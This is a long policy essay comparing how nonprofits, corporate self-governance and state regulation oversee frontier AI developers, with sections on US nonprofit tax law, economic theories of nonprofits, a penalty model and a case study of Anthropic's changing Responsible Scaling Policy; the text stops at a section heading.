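# Nonprofit organisations and the steering of AI: how they compare with corporate self-governance and state regulation

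## The three routes and the nonprofits involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the mix of laws, company rules and outside pressure that shapes how people build and use AI systems. Much of it concerns a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments can bind these companies by law, and the companies can make voluntary commitments. Various nonprofit organisations also try to make AI development safe and beneficial. They agree on good practice, campaign, grade companies, test models and, in one case, control a developer.

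All of this effort faces the problem of who can make a developer act safely when safety takes money or time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires staff and computing power, and a company that waits for the results may release after its rival. Suppose two developers would both be better off if both tested for three more months. Each still gains by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), a study of voluntary standards for labour, human rights and the environment, treats such dilemmas as the normal subject of regulation. It distinguishes them from coordination problems, such as agreeing on the shape of a plug, where each firm has more reason to join as others do. Unlike a plug standard, which firms mostly follow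 without being made to, a safety standard usually needs somebody to enforce it.

People inside the industry describe their position in similar terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even worried developers fear slowing down because rival companies or countries could get ahead. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Coxon alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that month of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, made the same complaint in the Los Angeles Times article *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025), calling AI the only US industry that makes powerful technology "completely unregulated". That is an exaggeration, since the European Union's AI Act and some US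 state laws bind AI companies in certain respects, but the point about incentives still holds. Not everyone accepts that the danger justifies slowing down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that the prediction of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science".

### Three routes

Corporate self-governance consists of the rules, promises and internal checks that AI companies adopt without any law requiring them to. Its main instrument is the safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called the promises in such documents if-then commitments and likened them to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company releases to learn from its faults. The argument for making such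 promises now is that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write polished rules, research could take decades to mature, and a company can revise a promise as it learns. The weakness is that the company can also water the promise down.

Companies also make joint promises. In late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a 308-word safety pact at the White House, agreeing to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. President Trump called it "almost a constitution". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law", as KSL reported in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Despite the setting, the pact is corporate self-governance, because no law requires the signatories to keep it.

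State regulation means binding rules that public authorities make and enforce. An authority with such powers can fine a company, forbid a product or demand documents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federal body but does not regulate in this sense, because it evaluates models only under voluntary agreements with their developers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. Binding rules are slow to pass. A bill in the US Congress needs 60 of 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thought an AI bill could get 60 Senate votes after the November 2026 elections but that overriding a veto would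 be "pretty hard". Karnofsky's point about timing applies here too, because rules made too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while waiting too long leaves the public exposed.

Nonprofit bodies make up the third route. Except for OpenAI's parent, they cannot give a developer orders, so they work through customers, employees, legislators, voters and courts, who have some power over it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit groups, could not itself stop OpenAI's planned move to a for-profit model, so it urged California's attorney general to do so. The episode is better evidence that nonprofits can draw attention to a problem than that they can hold AI companies to account, although Nonprofit Quarterly offered it as proof of the latter. The same article quotes a trial lawyer, William Holland, who said that community-led audits of AI systems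 "only work if they have enforcement teeth", and the power to enforce normally belongs to the state.

### What makes an organisation a nonprofit

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or managers. Economists have argued that this restriction is a reason to trust nonprofits. A nonprofit may still charge fees, pay reasonable salaries and build up reserves. In the United States, where many of the AI nonprofits operate, the IRS, the federal tax agency, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. "Nonprofit" describes how an organisation incorporates under state law. "Tax exempt" is a status that the agency grants. "Charitable" refers to exempt organisations that fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A charity risks losing its exemption if an insider, such as a director, takes any amount of its income for private gain.

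Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity accepts limits on its political activity, which Chung (2025) set out in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress. The charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may lobby for or against legislation, but only as an insubstantial part of its activities.

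How much lobbying counts as insubstantial depends on which of two tests applies. Most charities can choose a formula that lets them spend, tax-free, up to 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can put $250,000 into lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000). One that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling, so its limit stops rising even if it grows. By one count that Chung cites, fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the formula. The others fall under a vaguer standard, under which courts look at all of a charity's work and have accepted lobbying shares of between 5% and 20% of spending. AI companies face no ceiling of this kind.

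The limit still leaves charities room to influence policy, because many ways of doing so do not legally count as lobbying. Chung's examples include nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and discussion of broad social issues that does not address specific bills. A charity can therefore test models, publish findings and advise regulators on matters other than legislation without using any of its lobbying allowance. The boundary is unclear, though, because an appeal to the public to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

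Unlike a charity, a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and may back candidates so long as that is not its primary activity. Its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. It must keep a record of donors' names but need not report them to the tax agency in its annual return. A charity must report the names of its large donors, though for most charities these are not made public. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is a charity. Public First Action, which two former members of Congress formed in 2025 to press for AI safeguards, is a social welfare organisation. A group that wants both deductible gifts and unlimited lobbying can set up one of each, an arrangement the Supreme Court pointed to in 1983 when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying.

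Trade associations, which fall under section 501(c)(6), are also nonprofits and may lobby without limit for their member companies, so a nonprofit does not necessarily serve the public. An organisation can qualify under section 501(c)(3) by "testing for public safety", but according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, donors cannot deduct gifts to organisations that qualify this way. A body that tests AI models would presumably do better to base its exemption on scientific or educational work.

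### What the AI nonprofits do

Sorting nonprofits by function is more useful than sorting them by legal form, which is a poor guide to how they try to change a company's behaviour. One nonprofit may have several functions. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns, grades AI companies and gives grants.

| Function | What the nonprofit does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Seats companies, civil society groups and academics together to agree recommendations | Partnership on AI (founded 2016) |
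| Campaign | Presses companies, legislators or voters for change | Future of Life Institute (founded 2014); Public First Action |
| Grade | Scores companies' practices in public | Future of Life Institute, through its AI Safety Index; Ranking Digital Rights, on human rights |
| Test | Examines models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | METR; Transluce |
| Research | Studies the technology's effects and proposes policy | AI Now Institute |
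| Fund | Gives grants for other people's work | Future of Life Institute |
| Own | Controls a developer | OpenAI's nonprofit parent |

The Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute work in nearly opposite ways. The Partnership is a multi-stakeholder body that large technology companies, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, started in September 2016. By 2024 it had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries. At the end of 2025 its board included people from Apple, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, as well as academics, a foundation officer and a civil liberties lawyer. Its actions are largely limited to what its members will agree to. Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started the Institute in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute doesn't need any company's consent to publish its open letters and report cards,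 but companies are free to ignore them.

Testers stand between the two, because they judge the companies but depend on them for access. They drew little notice until September 2026, when Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. A CNBC story published the following month on Formosa Deportiva's site, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), found no settled answer to who should pay the testers, how much access they should have or whom they should report to.

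### Five tests for any overseer

Abbott and Snidal proposed that a scheme needs four things to regulate business well: expertise, the practical capacity to operate, independence from the firms it regulates, and representativeness. They had clothing factories, forests and coffee in mind. The list needs some adjusting for AI, because the companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge and so few of the would-be overseers can compel anything. The adjusted list has five tests: information, authority, independence, capacity and legitimacy.

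The test of information is whether the overseer can see inside the company, including its unreleased models. Developers pass it easily. Hatheway noted that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Outsiders have less access. For instance, the graders for the Future of Life Institute's index relied on public material and the companies' own survey answers.

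Authority is the overseer's ability to make the company act, and it comes in degrees. A regulator can impose a fine and a board can dismiss a chief executive, while a campaigner can only persuade. But Abbott and Snidal observed that firms often treat a voluntary standard as compulsory once customers, activists or their own trade association insist on it.

Independence means freedom from the influence of those the overseer judges. Money is the usual worry, but a company can also exert pressure by withdrawing access or by helping to design the review. Hatheway raised the last concern about a federal working group that included industry executives. The extreme case is capture, in which an overseer, whether a public agency or a charity, comes to serve those it oversees.

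Capacity depends on money, staff and speed. Robinson put the time between model generations at weeks, which makes it hard for bodies that legislate on a yearly cycle or depend on grants to keep up. Industry insiders have complained that CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine the newest systems. They have an interest in saying so, but the complaint may still be correct.

An overseer's legitimacy depends on who chose it and to whom it answers. Voters elect legislators but not the boards of charities, and Abbott and Snidal warned that even groups with sincere values may favour policies that please vocal activists or attract donors. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised the same doubt about rules that the largest developers write. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said people disagree about who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules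 are protecting", as Taha reported in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*.

No type of actor did well on everything in Abbott and Snidal's original list. Schemes run by firms had business knowledge and managerial skill but little independence. Campaign groups' schemes were independent and good at rousing opinion, but they had few resources, and critics often disputed their claim to speak for the public. States struggled to regulate conduct beyond their borders, but rich states had most of what they needed to regulate at home. This matters for AI because several of the leading developers are American. On this reasoning, the US government is limited less by its ability to regulate than by what Congress and the president will agree to.

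### Where the routes overlap

Joint schemes can combine the strengths of different actors, but they also involve suspicion and long bargaining. Abbott and Snidal found few schemes that included firms, campaigners and states together, and some of those were temporary or weak. The routes already overlap in AI, so it makes more sense to apply the five tests to a particular arrangement than to a whole route.

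Some campaigners receive company money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which argues for tighter rules on companies like Anthropic. Nonprofits also help shape law. The Future of Life Institute lobbied successfully for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. In March 2026 the governor of Florida directed state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harms from AI.

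Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would set benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and operate independently of government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier suggested a standards body with US government backing, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body would be a form of corporate self-governance unless it had legal powers, which would bring it closer to state regulation, though the industry would still pay for it under Hassabis's funding proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination, and Gomez has called the leading American companies a "cartel".

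OpenAI is the hardest case to classify because a nonprofit controls the company. If the nonprofit's directors held back a model on safety grounds, the decision would be both nonprofit oversight and corporate self-governance.

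## The economic case for and against relying on nonprofits

Businesses can sell most services and governments can pay for most of the rest, so economists have long asked why nonprofits exist. Their answers help show which parts of AI safety a nonprofit can supply. Economists didn't devise these theories with AI in mind, and each fits it imperfectly.

### Contract failure

Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, argued in 1980 that nonprofits arise from contract failure, which occurs when buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, say this usually happens when the buyer is not the person who receives the service. Someone who pays for a parent's nursing home, for instance, sees little of the care. A business could skimp on the care and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers cannot share out the savings as profit,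 so they have less reason to skimp and the buyer has some reason to trust them.

Contract failure describes only part of the problem with AI. Customers can judge whether a chatbot writes good code, but not whether its developer tested it properly for the ability to help make a biological weapon. However, contract failure concerns harm to the buyer, and if someone does build the weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything. Even a fully informed customer might therefore choose a cheaper or more capable model over a safer one. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and honest dealing between seller and customer does not remove it.

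The contract failure theory fits testers and graders better than developers. A donor who pays for tests of a model cannot easily repeat them, and neither can a legislator who reads the results. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the Michigan Law Review, argues that contract failure makes sense only for donors, and that nonprofits built to serve customers solve a different problem. If so, the case for the nonprofit form is stronger for a testing charity funded by gifts than for an AI developer funded by sales. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) treats OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit as a reason to ask again why any operating company would incorporate as a nonprofit. Its examples of nonprofit enterprises include most hospitals and universities. It also loosely includes Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose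 directors must weigh a stated public purpose.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, also disputes Hansmann's basic claim about trust, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to the usual comparison of what nonprofit and business managers would gain by cheating. Presumably managers weigh that gain against what they could lose, and those with little to gain may also have little to lose. A ban on paying out profits also doesn't stop a nonprofit tester from softening a report to keep its access to a company's models.

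### Government failure

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, the economist Burton Weisbrod explained nonprofits as a response to the limits of government. Some goods, such as clean air, benefit everyone whether or not they pay, so people have a reason to let others pay and businesses supply too little. The standard remedy is for the state to provide these goods using taxes. But politicians who need a majority tend to supply the amount wanted by the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want. Weisbrod proposed that people who want more give to nonprofits, which supply the extra.

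Suppose five voters want the state to spend $0, $10 million, $20 million, $50 million and $100 million a year on AI safety research. Three of the five will back any increase up to $20 million, and only two will back anything higher, so the state spends $20 million. The two who wanted more may then donate, though each would prefer that the other did.

Weisbrod's model describes a good part of AI safety work. Published methods for testing models are a public good, because any developer or regulator can use them, and people who worry about AI more than most can pay for them without persuading a majority first. The model is less good at explaining the demand for rules. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, report a May 2023 poll in which 54% of Americans wanted Congress to regulate AI for privacy, fairness and safety. Change Research conducted the poll for the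 Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so the wording may have encouraged that answer. Still, Congress has passed no general AI safety law since. If the median voter wants more regulation than the state supplies, the cause is probably lobbying and Senate procedure, which the model leaves out.

Another limit of relying on donations is that donors can pay for a test of a model but can't oblige a developer to take it or wait for the result. In a later paper on employment in nonprofits, Weisbrod listed regulation separately from nonprofit provision. His examples were environmental and workplace safety rules, through which the state requires or forbids particular ways of producing things. A duty to test a model before release belongs with those rules.

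### Voluntary failure

In Weisbrod's account, nonprofits fill gaps that governments leave. Lester Salamon, in *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government* (1987), instead expected voluntary groups to respond first to many problems, because mobilising a government takes more effort. A handful of people can start a charity, but government action requires somebody to gather information, rouse the public, persuade officials, pass a law and set up a programme. AI has followed this pattern, as the Future of Life Institute was founded ten years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

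Salamon argued for involving the state because charities have failings, which he called voluntary failure. He identified four and matched each to a strength of government.

| Voluntary failure | What goes wrong | What the state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Gifts are too small and unreliable, and often go where the need is least | Taxes, which people cannot opt out of |
| Particularism | Donors favour certain groups or causes | A concern for equal treatment |
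| Paternalism | People with money decide what others need, and recipients get gifts instead of rights | Democratic decisions and legal entitlements |
| Amateurism | Volunteers lack professional skills | Quality standards, certification and money for professional staff |

Raising enough money is a serious problem for nonprofits working on AI. A nonprofit cannot pay dividends, so it cannot sell shares to raise capital as AI companies do, and testing frontier models requires expensive staff and computers. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) cites private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for new holders of AI doctorates to explain why regulators struggle to hire. Nonprofits are unlikely to find it any easier.

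Nonprofit work on AI is also open to particularism and paternalism. Donors who fear human extinction fund different work from donors who worry about biased hiring software, and the public might divide the money differently. Where a field depends on a few large donors, their judgement has a large influence on what work gets done. Nobody has a right to a charity's tests, so if the grant ends, the testing may end too.

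The criticism of amateurism applies less well to AI nonprofits. AI testing organisations mostly employ paid specialists, although specialists who do not already work for a developer are in short supply. Salamon was also considering services such as health care and care of the poor, which the state often pays nonprofits to deliver. By the late 1980s, American nonprofits received four times as much from government as from private charity. Many AI nonprofits instead press the state for new laws, and a group that depends on public grants may hesitate to criticise the officials who award them.

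A government could still hire nonprofits to test models, and Salamon's theory is essentially an argument for such cooperation. But Salamon and Toepler warn that third parties gain much of the real discretion when a state acts through them. When a government guarantees bank loans, for example, loan officers with their own priorities choose the borrowers. Private auditors licensed to judge AI models would have similar discretion.

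### What would make a company adopt a safety measure

All three theories are about who supplies a service. For AI safety one also has to ask what would make a developer change its own behaviour. A simple model helps here. Suppose a company is deciding whether to adopt a safety measure, such as three more months of testing before release. It adopts the measure when

b + r + pF ≥ c

where b is the benefit that the company itself captures, r is the loss of reputation it avoids, p is the chance that somebody catches it breaking a rule, F is the penalty and c is the cost of the measure. The figures that follow are invented, and can be read as millions of dollars.

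Suppose the measure costs a company 10 (c) and brings it a benefit of 6 (b). Without outside pressure, the company skips the measure because it would lose 4. Public pressure alone could close that gap if it threatened a loss of reputation (r) worth 4. If the public takes no interest, r is 0 and a fine has to cover the whole gap. A company with a 0.1 chance of detection (p) expects to pay only a tenth of any fine, so the fine must be at least 40. If nonprofit testing raises the chance of detection to 0.3, a fine of about 13 is enough. In general, the penalty must be at least (c − b − r) / p.

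| Reputation at stake (r) | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty needed (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | any | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 13.3 |

Outside testers and regulators are complements, because the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. Better detection makes any given fine more effective, but without a fine, detection can change a company's behaviour only by damaging its reputation. Public pressure adds to the expected penalty instead of multiplying it, so campaigners can partly replace a regulator, or allow a legislature to settle for a smaller fine, which is probably easier to pass. Nonprofits can also reduce c. If companies and outside experts agree on a good test, each company avoids the cost of inventing its own. A voluntary promise carries no legal penalty, so it depends on b and r.

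### Where the model breaks

A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the company in the example is worth 30. A fine of 40 then deters it no more than a fine of 30, and with a one-in-ten chance of detection the expected loss is at most 3. No fine, however large, can close the gap of 4. Better detection helps because at p = 0.3 the required fine falls to about 13, which the company can pay.

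Lawsuits after a disaster are weaker still. Suppose the measure costs 10 and removes a 1% chance of harm worth 2,000. It saves society 20 on average, so it is worth taking. But the company can lose no more than the 30 it is worth, so the measure saves it only 0.3 in damages on average. Mueller and Yoo point out that careless American AI firms can already face negligence and product liability claims, which is a reasonable answer for ordinary injuries. For harms larger than any company could pay for, an authority would have to act beforehand, for instance by penalising skipped tests or forbidding release.

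The model also treats the cost as fixed, but part of it is business lost to rivals. A national law can bind every domestic developer and still leave foreign ones free to release early. If foreign competition raises the cost from 10 to 14, the gap doubles to 8, and even with p at 0.3 the penalty must rise to about 27. A foreign developer with no staff, assets or customers in the country may face no penalty. One that wants customers there is easier to regulate, because the state can make compliance a condition of selling.

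### Private standards instead of regulation

Mueller and Yoo draw a stronger conclusion from the weaknesses of the state, arguing that private standards would govern AI better than conventional regulation does. These standards are agreed specifications that companies adopt by choice, such as a procedure for testing a model's security or a format for disclosing its known flaws. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards are imperfect, but argue that they compare well with regulation in practice and that it is a mistake to reject them for falling short of an unattainable ideal.

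One argument for letting companies set standards is that they can try several and keep the best. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had greater range and speed. Governments have sometimes chosen badly. The Clipper Chip, a US scheme from the 1990s to give police access to encrypted communications, attracted few users, and a researcher found serious flaws in it.

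Wi-Fi is a misleading precedent for safety standards, though, because companies gained from adopting it, as they did with a standard plug shape. In the model's terms, b was already larger than c. Mueller and Yoo concede that other standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, can impose costs on a company without any immediate benefit. Competition may then favour the least demanding standard. Mueller and Yoo doubt that it would, because a company that chose a lax standard over a more legitimate one would risk a public backlash, but that depends on the public noticing the choice.

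Another argument for nonprofits is that people who build AI systems know more than most officials about how those systems fail, and standards bodies can use that knowledge directly. But the same knowledge makes capture easier, because a company can steer a technical choice in its own favour without less expert participants noticing. Consensus rules do not always protect the minority. Mueller and Yoo describe a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of those groups object to a proposal. The body could still declare a consensus, as long as it had made a genuine effort to meet the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each class of participant instead.

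Some existing AI standards bodies are not very open. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which jointly run one of the main AI programmes, work through national bodies and give independent experts and civil society groups no formal way to take part directly. Their main standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs to read. Mueller and Yoo reply that regulators are captured too, which weakens the case for regulation but does not make private standards any more independent. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did.

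Their argument about speed is more persuasive. EU officials had spent over a year on the draft AI Act when the success of ChatGPT forced lawmakers to rework it for general-purpose models. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, but a fixed threshold can go out of date. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing. Standards bodies can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can, but they make mistakes when they hurry. In the 1980s ISO planned a complete set of network standards in advance, with the support of many governments, and lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already shown to work. A law can in any case set the duty and leave the technical detail to a standard. The AI Act, for example, leaves much of the detail to European standards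 bodies.

A standard can also spread across borders more easily than a law, but this does not by itself solve the problem of rivals abroad, because a foreign company will adopt a costly standard only if it has its own reasons to. Hemphill and Longstreet, who also favour private governance, acknowledge that countries will not all follow international AI standards that go against their economic, military or political interests.

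The main weakness of this approach is that nonprofits lack the power to enforce their rules. Mueller and Yoo would rely on public backlash, existing liability law, official action against companies that falsely claim to follow a standard, and the threat of new regulation. All but the backlash depend on the state. Their argument is therefore stronger on who should write technical rules than on who should enforce them. Hemphill and Longstreet come close to admitting this when they cite research suggesting that industry rules under government oversight hold the greatest promise.

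### Promises that forestall law

Mueller and Yoo emphasise the threat of regulation. A company that fears a harsh law may adopt strict standards to avoid it, and they cite a 2000 study of corporate environmentalism by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett as evidence. But the same fear can produce weak promises. The model above leaves out this problem because it takes the penalty as given, when in practice companies can influence whether there is a penalty at all.

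Suppose a new law would cost the company 40, and a public gesture of good faith would make the law ten percentage points less likely to pass. The gesture is then worth 4 to the company, just enough to cover its shortfall on the real safety measure, so the threat of law could work as Mueller and Yoo hope. But if a vague promise costing 1 would reassure legislators equally well, the company does better to make the promise and skip the measure. The threat improves safety only when legislators can tell the measure from the promise. Nonprofits can help them by checking what companies do, or make matters worse by lending credibility to promises that nobody checks.

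Voluntary bodies may delay new laws. Legislators can point to a new partnership or pact as a reason to wait, and companies can cite their membership as proof of responsibility. Civil society groups that might have campaigned for a statute spend their time negotiating recommendations. Once the political pressure has passed, a company can quietly drop its promise. Critics of AI ethics principles call such gestures "ethics washing", and Hemphill and Longstreet accept that voluntary rules can justify bad behaviour faster than a formal regulatory process would.

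Voluntary work can also speed up legislation by giving legislators practices that somebody has already tried, which was part of Karnofsky's reason for wanting early promises from companies. Courts may treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, as Mueller and Yoo note, so a standard can gain some legal weight without a statute. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed without the voluntary scheme. One practical sign is how member companies react when a legislature proposes to make their promises compulsory. A company that means to keep a promise loses little if the law requires it, at least when the law copies the promise closely and binds the company's rivals too.

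## Corporate self-governance and market pressure

A safety framework turns a general promise to be careful into a procedure. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy makes a good case study because the company has rewritten it several times and publishes a log of the changes.

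### How a safety framework works

The version in force from May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), is typical of the early design. For each danger Anthropic set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. One threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The procedure ran as follows:

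1. Staff checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in full. A fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, counted as notable. So did six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting.
2. If the model was notably more capable, staff ran the full tests on a version without its safety training, since an attacker might find a way round that training. They tried to draw out the dangerous ability with the resources a realistic attacker would have.
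3. Staff wrote a report arguing that the model fell well short of the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded.
4. If it failed, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold and moved to a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. For the weapons threshold, these had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most criminals from stealing the model.
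5. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would use stopgaps that gave the same protection or, failing that, withdraw the model. It would also pause the training of any comparable model until the security measures were in place.

Anthropic therefore had sufficient reason to protect a model if it could not show that the model was safe enough, even without proof that it was dangerous.

The weak point is that executives control the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue, made it jointly with an employee. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, were told of a decision before release but did not have to approve it. Other companies leave executives at least as much freedom. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leaders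 can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. At xAI, no procedure links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

A company can also change the framework itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Others made it looser. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained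 model) from stealing the weights. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question did not depend on it. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company loosened a rule because the rule was mistaken or because the change was convenient.

### The retreat from pause promises

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautioned that the institute has long campaigned on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anyone can check the finding about Anthropic, though, by comparing the company's documents.

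When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The change came with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the May 2025 text with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the July 2026 revision of the new policy.

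| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", but promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic "cannot commit" to it alone |
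| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, but the board and trust must approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks rivals already pose |
| Public account of risk | Key materials from the tests of each model | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's promise to delay now covers only what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The promise applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and lasts only as long as that lead. It also applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions before it proceeds. In both cases a company loses little by waiting, because it has no close rival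 or its rivals are being careful too. The promise does not apply when several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It described a "collective action problem" in which a careful developer pauses, others carry on and the developer with the weakest protections sets the pace. This is another example of the prisoner's dilemma. One executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

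The thresholds had also proved hard to apply, as Anthropic (2026) admitted when it announced the new policy. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Some of the higher protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also note that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a costly pause.

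The public may have lost less from the change than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund point out that, since 2024, a footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the company did not weaken any protection already in place. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to think that admitting the limits of a promise is better than keeping one on paper and breaking it. They still accept that the public lost something, because a real pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have moved governments to act. A report in which a company admits high risk and then justifies the release anyway probably won't.

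The loss of trust is harder to dismiss. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that on more than a dozen occasions. The post argues that each revision should be judged on its merits, with no presumption for or against change. That is a fair way to judge a policy but a poor basis for relying on one, because a promise is meant to hold even when its maker would prefer to do something else. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some observers now regard all such commitments as worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic did introduce the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, at what it called reasonable cost, though it withdrew its commitment to pause before that commitment had been tested.

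### The White House Accord

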